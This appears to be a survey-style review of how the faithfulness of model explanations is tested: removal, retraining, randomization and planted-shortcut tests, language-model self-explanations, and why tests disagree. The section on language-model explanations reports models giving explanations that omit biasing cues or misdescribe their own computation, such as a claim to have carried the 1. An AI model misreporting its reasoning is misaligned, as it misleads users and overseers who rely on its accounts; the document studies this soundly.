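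The theorem is about what users cannot learn from methods that are both complete and linear. Such methods exist, and SHAP is one of them. Later papers sometimes misreport this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

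A worst-case theorem may not matter much for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether slightly raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to guessing on images.

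There are ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. If the question is about a tiny change, the gradient is enough to answer it. Otherwise, the user can run the model many times with altered features and see what it does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but the loan model needs only eight.

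### Explanations of models known to be simple

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other explainers. It starts with all the models the reader considers possible and keeps those that give the observed output. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining models could predict on a random sample of other inputs.

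By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. This is true even when the model is a sum of such trees that each use one feature, where a SHAP value is exactly the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. A deep enough tree can treat the applicant's precise income as a special case, so even an exact explanation of this applicant's score tells the reader nothing certain about anyone else's. Any finite number of explanations has the same problem. But SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow, because a shallow tree has few distinct outputs and can't make many special cases.

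A counterfactual explanation is more informative when it comes with a guarantee. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Without further assumptions, this implies nothing about £44,000 or £46,000. If the bank also guarantees that no smaller change would have worked, the applicant learns that £44,000 would have led to a refusal. Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search for a nearby alternative and can't give this guarantee.

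Their standard is strict, because evidence can be useful even if it rules nothing out for certain. They leave a probabilistic version to future work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. Gradients do relatively well on tabular data, which suggests that trained models are often simpler than the worst cases in the proofs.

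Caraker and colleagues consider a different requirement, that a ranking of features should stay the same when the model is retrained. When two features are closely correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, retraining can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both models must be wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of this, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. The proof limits what one ranking can convey about a family of models, but each model can still have its own faithful ranking.

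### Useful falsehoods in science

Explanations that are partly false may still help people understand a model. Scientists often use deliberate falsehoods, called idealizations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and leaving them out makes it easier to see what does matter. Sullivan reports that Fleisher argued in 2022 that explainers such as LIME also produce idealizations, because they simplify the model and highlight the features that make a difference. If Fleisher is right, Rudin's observation that explanations are wrong in places is not enough reason to reject them.

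Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but doubts that LIME and SHAP reliably succeed as idealizations. An idealization can fail, as one did in the Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. They later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. It had distorted what people wanted to know, whereas the gas law's distortion hardly affects the answer.

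One test Sullivan proposes is to remove the features an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. In the loan model, removing features one at a time suggests that the missed payment and the high balance are both irrelevant. Removing both together lowers the applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.4 and the lender approves the loan, so an explanation that treats both as irrelevant fails. A rationale containing only the missed payment omits most of the model but passes, because a missed payment alone is enough for a denial.

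### Declared and hidden simplifications

The gas law also works because its users generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. People who receive explanations of a model often don't know enough about the model to see where the explanations are inaccurate. Sullivan therefore counts an idealization as a failure if it misleads readers, even when it is mathematically sound.

Rudin proposes calling approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". Her example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could fairly summarise how scores vary between groups and still misdescribe how COMPAS computes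 them.

Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the assumptions behind every attribution, such as what a missing feature means and which reference case the method compares the input with. If a chart ranks credit history first, the loan applicant may believe that it contributed more to the denial than the other two problems did. The lender could add that the ranking averages over the orders in which the problems might be added, and that the missed payment and the high balance overlap. The applicant could then draw the narrower, correct conclusion that credit history had the largest average contribution across those orders.

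A declaration helps only if it is specific enough for the reader's case. Sullivan cites an evaluation in which the best explainer approached 85% agreement with the model. Publishing that figure would be better than hiding it, but an applicant still would not know whether the explainer agreed with the model in their own case.

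## How is faithfulness tested?

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications and sorted the measures of explanation quality it found into 41 groups, some of which concern qualities other than faithfulness, such as how short an explanation is. In most tests of faithfulness, the tester changes the input, the model or the training data and checks whether the explanation fits what happens.

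### Removing features

If an explanation is right about which features matter, deleting those features should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two scores for rationales. Both start from the score that the model gives its chosen output on the full input:

- Comprehensiveness = (score on the full input) − (score with the rationale removed). Higher is better, because a large fall means that the model was using what the rationale names.
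- Sufficiency = (score on the full input) − (score on the rationale alone). Lower is better, because a small fall means that the rationale is almost enough to produce the output.

This sufficiency is a fall in the score, unlike the probability of the same name in Dasgupta and colleagues' framework, where higher was better.

The loan applicant with all three problems has a denial score of 0.9, and the rationale given is "short credit history". Without the short history the score would be 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With only the short history it would be 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Together these numbers describe the rationale fairly, since the short history raised the score but would have led to an approval on its own.

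A rationale that lists all three features would get the best possible scores, 0.8 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. The tester therefore has to control for length. When an explainer gives every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words as the rationale and average the results. They also score a random ordering of the words for comparison.

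The table below shows their results for one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The last column measures how closely each explainer's ranking agreed with the words people marked as evidence, where higher values are closer.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
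| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both removal scores, but attention weights matched human highlights much better. A tester who judged the explainers by human highlights would have picked attention weights, which had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

These scores depend on the model as well as the explainer. On full-length articles about clinical trials, where DeYoung and colleagues had to use an older and much less accurate model, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006 and random order scored −0.001. No rationale can score well if the model barely responds to any small set of words, so the low score doesn't show that LIME is thirty times less faithful on medical text.

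For images, *RISE* (2018) plots a curve instead of choosing a cutoff. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the class after each step. If the explanation is good, the probability falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

SHAP ranks credit history first for the loan applicant, with the missed payment and the high balance tied behind it. Deleting credit history lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6. Deleting the missed payment next leaves the score at 0.6, and then deleting the high balance lowers it to 0.1. The missed payment therefore looks useless, but if we had deleted the high balance before the missed payment, the balance would have looked useless instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods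 Correctly Attribute Features?* that this happens whenever a model computes an "or" of two features that are both present.

Deletion curves only use the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. Their measure, infidelity, treats an attribution as a set of predictions about how the output will change, and averages the squared errors:

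infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the model, x is the input and φ is the list of attribution numbers. I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over many such changes. The term I · φ is the fall in the output predicted by the attribution, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. For yes/no features, the predicted fall is the sum of the attribution numbers of the removed features.

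Suppose the tester removes the missed payment, the high balance or both, each a third of the time. SHAP gives each feature 0.25. Its errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its infidelity is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.042. Giving each feature one sixth lowers infidelity to 0.028, the lowest possible value, and giving each feature zero raises it to 0.083. But if the tester only removes one feature at a time, giving each feature zero results in an infidelity of 0, a perfect score.

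Yeh and colleagues prove this more generally. Gradients, occlusion and SHAP values each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. A low score therefore shows that an attribution predicts the effects of the changes the tester chose, and the tester needs a reason for choosing them. For photographs, they argue against deleting random scattered pixels, because the surrounding pixels still carry almost all the information, and delete square patches instead.

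All of these tests remove features, which produces inputs unlike the training data, the same problem that Madsen and colleagues raised about SHAP. When the score falls, the tester cannot tell whether the model has lost information it was using or is just reacting to a strange input.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem is. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original model must have failed largely because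 the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

They proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
3. Train new models from scratch on each altered training set and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
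4. Compare the result with what happens when the pixels are a random selection.

The retrained models should be less accurate when the explainer is better. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each setting because training runs on the same data can give slightly different results.

By this test, several popular explainers were no better than chance. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop did less damage than removing random ones. Guided Backprop is a variant of gradients that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine many heat-maps computed from noisy copies of the same image, did far better than chance on all three image datasets.

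Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but the tester then measures a different model from the one that was explained. Suppose a lender's model relies on income, and the records also contain each applicant's tax payments. An explainer correctly ranks income first. The tester deletes income and retrains, the new model learns to use tax payments instead, and accuracy stays the same. ROAR would then count a correct explanation as a poor one, as Zhou and colleagues observe. Hooker and colleagues knew about this limitation, and their answer is to remove features in increasing amounts, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last of the interchangeable features is gone. This helps detect redundancy in the data but does not show which of the interchangeable features the original model used.

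The shape of a heat-map can also affect its score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat-maps before running the test. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about it, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They attribute this to blurred maps removing connected regions instead of scattered dots. In an experiment with photographs of birds that used no explanations, removing a random half of the pixels left accuracy after retraining at 71%, while removing a randomly placed rectangle of the same area cut it to 28%.

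This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels from all over the image, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of what they remove. A good ROAR score is decent evidence that an explainer found the parts of the image that carry information about the label, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on them.

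### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) were worried about heat-maps that look right for the wrong reason. They showed that some explainers' heat-maps are very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a model, and so cannot explain one.

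Their main test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step, they compute a new heat-map and compare it with the original. If the map is still the same once the weights are random, it did not depend on what the network had learned. In a second version, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train the network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. An explainer that depends on the relation between images and labels should give different maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels.

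Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions, passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Backprop combined with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its map after several layers were randomized, but the positive and negative values were rearranged so much that the correlation with the original map was about zero. Someone looking only at the pictures would have missed this change.

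Failing the test seems to be a serious defect, since nobody can use a map to find faults in a model if the map would be the same for any model. Passing is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that ranked the loan model's features exactly backwards would still pass as long as its ranking changed when the weights changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that an explainer can fail a sanity check because of the choice of task. One of the original datasets consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. A trained network's map ought to highlight the digit, since nothing else is in the picture, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. The two maps can then match, and the explainer can fail the check, even though it is sensitive to the model.

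To check this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct map would look different. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backprop's map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label, while its maps for networks without this training highlighted both objects. Plain gradients did the same. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should use an explainer that is independent of the model, but they conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to show which of the existing explainers is better.

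Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank explainers, partly because it favors noisy maps. Testers often use a similarity index to measure how much a map has changed, and two unrelated patterns of random dots have a similarity close to zero. An explainer whose maps are noisy will therefore seem very sensitive to the model.

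The other reason is that a partly scrambled network keeps some of what it learned. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, scrambling the layers above cannot make the output depend on that surface, so a faithful map will give the lake almost no importance before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues found such regions in a well-known image network after randomizing every layer above the twelfth. They also covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backprop, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test, clearly outperformed plain gradients on this measure.

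This second objection applies only to partial scrambling, so it cannot explain why Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights, though Yona and Greenfeld's point about the choice of images may explain it. It is reasonable to use the test as a filter, rejecting explainers that fail on a task where the right answer would clearly have changed and putting those that pass through other tests.

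Researchers still use randomization in this way. A faster version compares the trained network with a completely random one and does not measure similarity at all. As *REPEAT* (2024) explains, the idea is that importance should be scattered evenly over the image for a random network and concentrated in a few places for a trained one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula, where "complexity" measures how scattered the explanation is:

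score = (complexity for the random model − complexity for the trained model) ÷ complexity for the trained model

A positive score counts as a pass. This version no longer rewards an explainer for producing noise, but it assumes that a trained model relies on a few features. If a model uses the whole image, a faithful map will get a low score.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies the original test to explanations that divide an image classifier's score among parts of the image and pairs of parts. Randomizing the final stage of a bird classifier reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0. Explanations made of random noise would have shown the same fall, but their contributions would not add up to the model's score, as these do to within rounding error on all 5,794 test images. Neither result shows that the score is divided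 correctly among the parts.

### Comparing with a known answer

Testing is more direct when we know how the model works. The loan model's formula does not include the applicant's postal code, so an explanation that cites the postal code is false. Zhou and colleagues argue that giving weight to a feature the model ignores is an error under any definition of importance. However, the formula does not determine how much of the score to attribute to the missed payment and how much to the high balance.

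With neural networks, researchers can get close to this by making the data themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests feature attributions in a fully synthetic setting, which it likens to a laboratory where researchers can examine a method before using it in the real world. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

A compromise is to plant a shortcut, meaning a feature that reveals the label, in real data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They had seen four common explainers disagree about the word "eastwood" in one film review. One ranked it the most important word, two ranked it the least important, and the fourth ranked it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was using actors' names would not have known what to conclude.

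Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut. The simplest is a single invented word that always goes with one label. A harder one is a pair of invented words whose order determines the label.
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the invented words at random positions, and set the labels to match the shortcut. Add these to the original dataset, making it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model on the original data.
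4. Test both models on new texts where only the shortcut predicts the label.
5. If the first model succeeds and the control fails, check how high each explainer ranks the invented words.

The models trained on mixed data were correct on at least 99.7% of the texts in the fourth step, and the control models were correct on 50%, which is chance. Some of the most popular versions of the explainers did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well on BERT, a leading language model of the time. Details of the set-up, such as how one combines the many gradient values for a single word, mattered a good deal.

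### Why high accuracy is not enough

This procedure needs the control model because a model can be almost always right without using the planted feature, even when that feature predicts the label perfectly.

But the model may have another way to predict correctly. Suppose a clerk has stamped the file of every borrower who later defaulted, and a model trained on these files predicts defaults with 99% accuracy. The model may have learned to look for the stamp, or it may have learned to predict defaults from missed payments and card balances without using the stamp. An explanation that ignored the stamp would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, but we can't tell from the accuracy which case we have.

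Zhou and colleagues found this fault in an earlier benchmark, which placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds. Its creators had assumed that a correct explanation would point only to the background, because their model could classify the pictures from the background alone. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it could also classify the pictures from the animal alone, so an explanation pointing to the animal was not necessarily unfaithful.

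Their solution is to make the natural features useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of similar-looking bird species and, for each pair of species, reassigned the labels at random. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A model that ignored the alteration would now be right only half the time on average. In general, if each of two labels keeps its original value with probability r, a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. High accuracy then proves that the model uses the alteration, apart from a small chance of lucky guesses on a finite test set.

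Of 100 models trained in this way, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. Heat-maps for these models should have put nearly all the importance inside the altered regions. SHAP did best of the five explainers, putting 69% there on average. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that spread importance at random would have scored about 40%. SHAP therefore did better than chance, but almost a third of the importance it assigned was in places that could not have helped the model.

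The right answer is also easy to misjudge because a model can rely on the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have a watermark at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image just by detecting that the top is empty, and a faithful explanation would then point to the empty top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a watermark could have been as part of the correct answer.

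Researchers can also show that a model uses a feature by making that feature cause errors. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a small patch to some training images of dogs and then, at test time, to images of ships. As the share of patched dogs in the training data increased, the model misclassified more patched ships, which shows that it relied more on the patch. More of the pixels that the explainer ranked as most important also fell inside the patch, as they should if the explainer is faithful. This check doesn't require scrambling the labels, so the rest of the task stays realistic.

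Even a carefully designed test leaves some uncertainty. A model that uses a watermark may use only one corner of it, yet an explanation that highlights the whole watermark would receive a full score. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention the related criticism that a fixed answer does not depend on the particular model being explained. They also warn that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model uses the intended features. An explainer that can find an invented word or a watermark may still miss a fault spread over many weak features. A failure on these tests is stronger evidence than a pass, because a planted shortcut should be an easy case.

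### Explanations written by language models

An explanation in ordinary sentences contains no list of numbers to check, and it may not refer to specific words in the input. The first tests therefore checked whether explanations mentioned things they should have. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the input until the model changed its answer, then checked whether its new explanation included those words. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues that pushed the model towards a certain answer, such as a set of worked examples where the right option was always the first, and checked whether the model acknowledged the cue. They tested reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which is not a post-hoc explanation because it can influence the answer.

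Suppose a language model approves a loan application written as a letter. A tester adds the sentence "I rent my flat" to the letter, and the model now refuses the loan, giving as its reason that the applicant's credit history is too short. The credit history has not changed, so the explanation leaves out the added sentence, which changed the decision.

The explanation may still be true, however. The model may weigh credit history more heavily for people who rent, in which case the history did contribute to the refusal. Passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful either, because a model that repeats every detail of the letter will always mention the added sentence. Like tests that plant shortcuts in images, cue tests only cover influences that the tester thought of.

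The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. More recent work also uses different methods. One compares what the answer depends on with what the explanation depends on. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) describes a measure of this kind, Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP. The tester computes two SHAP values for each input word, one for its contribution to the answer and one for its contribution to the explanation. If the same words matter to both, the explanation counts as consistent with the answer.

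CC-SHAP gives a graded score and doesn't require the tester to invent edits or cues, although computing SHAP values does involve replacing parts of the input. However, an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe how the model used them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and then claimed to have carried the 1, which misdescribed its calculation. The sum and the explanation presumably both depended on those two numbers, so CC-SHAP could give the explanation a high consistency score.

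Another approach is to edit the explanation instead of the question. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model makes the smallest changes to its explanation that would make it support a different answer. In a separate session, the model answers the original question given the edited explanation, and the tester checks how this affects the answer. The result is either "faithful" or "unfaithful".

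The paper combines a similar check with two others into a second score. In the first of these two, the model writes questions based on its explanation, and the tester checks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. In the second, the tester removes the words the model named as important and checks whether the model recognises that it no longer has enough information. The second is a removal test adapted to language models, with the model supplying its own rationale.

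These procedures are convenient because the model carries out most of the steps, but they test something somewhat different from the original question. If a model changes its answer when given an edited explanation, we learn that it will follow an argument in its input, but not that it used the original argument to reach its original answer. A model that follows almost any argument it is given could do well on this test whatever had caused its answers.

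Mayne and colleagues' test avoids this by showing the explanation only to other models, which try to predict the tested model's answers to altered questions. The score is the share of a predictor's remaining error that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% of the time with them, the explanations have closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction.

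Predictions are compared with and without the explanation because a good predictor can often guess the answer to the altered question on its own. Without this comparison, an empty explanation of an easy case would get a high score. Mayne and colleagues compare their approach to LIME. A written explanation has the same role as LIME's weighted sum, except that another model has to read it to make predictions. The result therefore depends partly on how well that model reads, which is a reason to use five different predictors, as they do.

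A gain in prediction is evidence about the model's behaviour, not its internal steps. The closest thing to a known answer about those steps is a trace of the internal computation, such as Anthropic's trace of how Claude does addition. Behavioural tests are much easier to run on many explanations, but their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes this variation and still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

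## Why do tests of faithfulness disagree?

Two tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when both work as intended. For example, the loan model gives a denial score of 0.9 to an applicant with a missed payment (A), a high balance (B) and a short credit history (C). Suppose one explainer returns the rationale "missed payment" and another returns "short credit history".

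| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Short credit history | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

A missed payment alone gives a score of 0.6, so it does better on sufficiency. But removing it does not change the score while the high balance remains, so credit history does better on comprehensiveness. These numbers are exact, so more data or computing would not make the two tests agree.

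The ranking from a single test can also reverse when the tester changes a setting. This can happen with infidelity, the mean squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the score. One attribution gives A, B and C their SHAP values, which are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. Another gives each feature the effect of removing it alone, which is 0, 0 and 0.3.

| Features removed at a time | Infidelity of (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | Infidelity of (0, 0, 0.3) |
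|---|---|---|
| One | 0.042 | 0 |
| Two | 0.042 | 0.083 |

The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) is wrong only when A and B are both removed, and SHAP's attribution is wrong only when exactly one of them is removed.

Such reversals can have sources other than the "or" in the loan model. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and three attributions for one of its outputs. A different attribution scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The attribution with a perfect infidelity of 0 scores worst on the other two tests.

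### Three choices behind every test

These tests conflict because they differ in the three choices in Shanklin and colleagues' common form for tests: which altered inputs to use, how to judge the model's response to them, and how to combine the results.

The two rows of the infidelity table differ only in the altered inputs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ both in the altered inputs and in how the response is interpreted, since a fall in the score counts for the rationale under comprehensiveness but against it under sufficiency.

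Which attribution scores best can also depend on how the tester combines the errors from different removals. Suppose the tester removes each single feature and each pair, which makes six removals. The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) predicts five of them exactly and is off by 0.5 on the sixth. SHAP predicts two exactly and is off by 0.25 on the other four. Both have a mean squared error of 0.042. Counting exact predictions would favor (0, 0, 0.3), while comparing the largest errors would favor SHAP.

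Shanklin and colleagues sort their eight tests into three groups:

- **Correspondence.** The attribution numbers should match the changes in the score. Infidelity belongs here, as does faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of features and correlates each fall in the score with the sum of those features' numbers.
- **Dependence.** Disturbing the features that the explanation calls important should move the score. Comprehensiveness belongs here.
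- **Retained support and invariance.** Keeping the important features should keep the score high, or disturbing the unimportant ones should leave it unchanged. Sufficiency belongs here.

Conflicts between tests of dependence (comprehensiveness) and retained support (sufficiency) can show how features interact. If a feature does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, the model can probably use another feature in its place, as it can use the high balance in place of the missed payment. The opposite pattern suggests that the feature works only in combination with others. If the lender's rule had required both a missed payment and a high balance, instead of either one, removing the missed payment would have lowered the applicant's score by the full 0.5, but the missed payment alone would have added nothing.

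### Conflicts in real models

Developers often turn to these tests because explainers disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that practitioners have to choose between conflicting explanations, which is hard because they lack reliable, general-purpose measures. If the tests also conflict, practitioners have to resolve that disagreement too.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) looked for such conflicts in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They scored heat-maps from four explainers on 10,000 test images and added an edge detector as a control because it doesn't use the network. One test, called deletion, removed the most important pixels first. Another removed the least important pixels first, so a good heat-map should make the network's confidence fall slowly.

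The two tests gave opposite rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the pixel values scored best, depending on what replaced the pixels. When the least important were removed first, the gradient method came last, and the edge detector, which cannot be faithful to any network, was among the best.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. Edge-like maps give little importance to large blocks of a single colour, and painting such a block with the average colour removes little information. SHAP and the gradient method also give negative numbers to pixels that count against the chosen class, and the test removed those pixels first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images confidence was already above 99% and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, both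 methods beat random removal.

Tomsett and colleagues checked whether each test ranked the explainers in the same order from one image to the next. Their statistic is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for random rankings, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A test's average score is therefore a poor guide to choosing an explainer for a particular image. This doesn't prove that the tests measure badly, because an explainer may be more faithful on some images than on others. The study covered one network, and it presents the results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate of how often it does.

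Similar conflicts occur with text. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranks four explanations of a model's verdict on the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME comes first on a test that counts how many top-ranked words one must delete to change the verdict, but last on sufficiency. For an explainer that deletes one word at a time, the two rankings are reversed.

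*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compares two pass-or-fail scores on language models' explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Across four models, the scores disagreed on an average of 48% of the explanations (range 36% to 54%), close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. One score was more lenient, passing the explanation in about two thirds of the disagreements.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, in this case for graph neural networks, which process data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. An explanation that is highly faithful by one measure may be unfaithful by another.

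Some reported disagreement is less worrying than it sounds. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three measures on five tabular datasets, using three explainers with four reference points each. The prediction gap adds noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the prediction moves. Ablation disturbs the features in ranked order and tracks the model's performance. The third measure uses topology to compare the overall shape of each set of explanations with that of the others, and the set closest to the rest scores best.

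Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the three measures. But on all five datasets, the prediction gap and ablation give the same top three explanations in the same order. Only the topological measure gives a different top three. This is to be expected, because it measures agreement among explainers. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness and would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor.

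More troubling, Barr and colleagues found that a test's settings can change its result. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the reference point that scored best on the prediction gap depended on how many features received noise. One scored best for up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and another for more than 41. They found no theoretical reason to choose any particular number.

### Testing the tests

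Tests may disagree because they measure different things, as in the loan model, or because at least one of them measures poorly. To tell these cases apart, researchers have tried to evaluate the tests themselves.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests ten measures of explanation quality, two of which concern faithfulness, against two requirements on four image datasets. A measure's results should stay about the same after a change to the image or the network that is too small to alter the predicted class, and should change clearly after a disruptive one.

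The faithfulness tests were among the least stable. On ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues ranked three explainers before and after small changes that left the prediction alone, and counted how often an explainer kept its place. With faithfulness correlation, this happened about 34% of the time. Random rankings would match a third of the time, so the test's ranking for a single image was almost entirely unstable. Pixel-flipping, a form of deletion test, did better at about 71%. Such small changes should rarely reverse the order of the explainers, so the instability is a fault of measurement.

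Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure need not be a valid one. One of the ten measures ranked the explainers in exactly the same order every time, but it only calculates how widely an explanation spreads importance. It would be just as stable for an explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

Chan and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring whether the tests are valid. They paired explanations from real explainers with random numbers and measured how often a test scored the real explanation as more faithful, which they call the test's diagnosticity. They used 8,000 pairs for each of two models on three text datasets.

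| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words deleted before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

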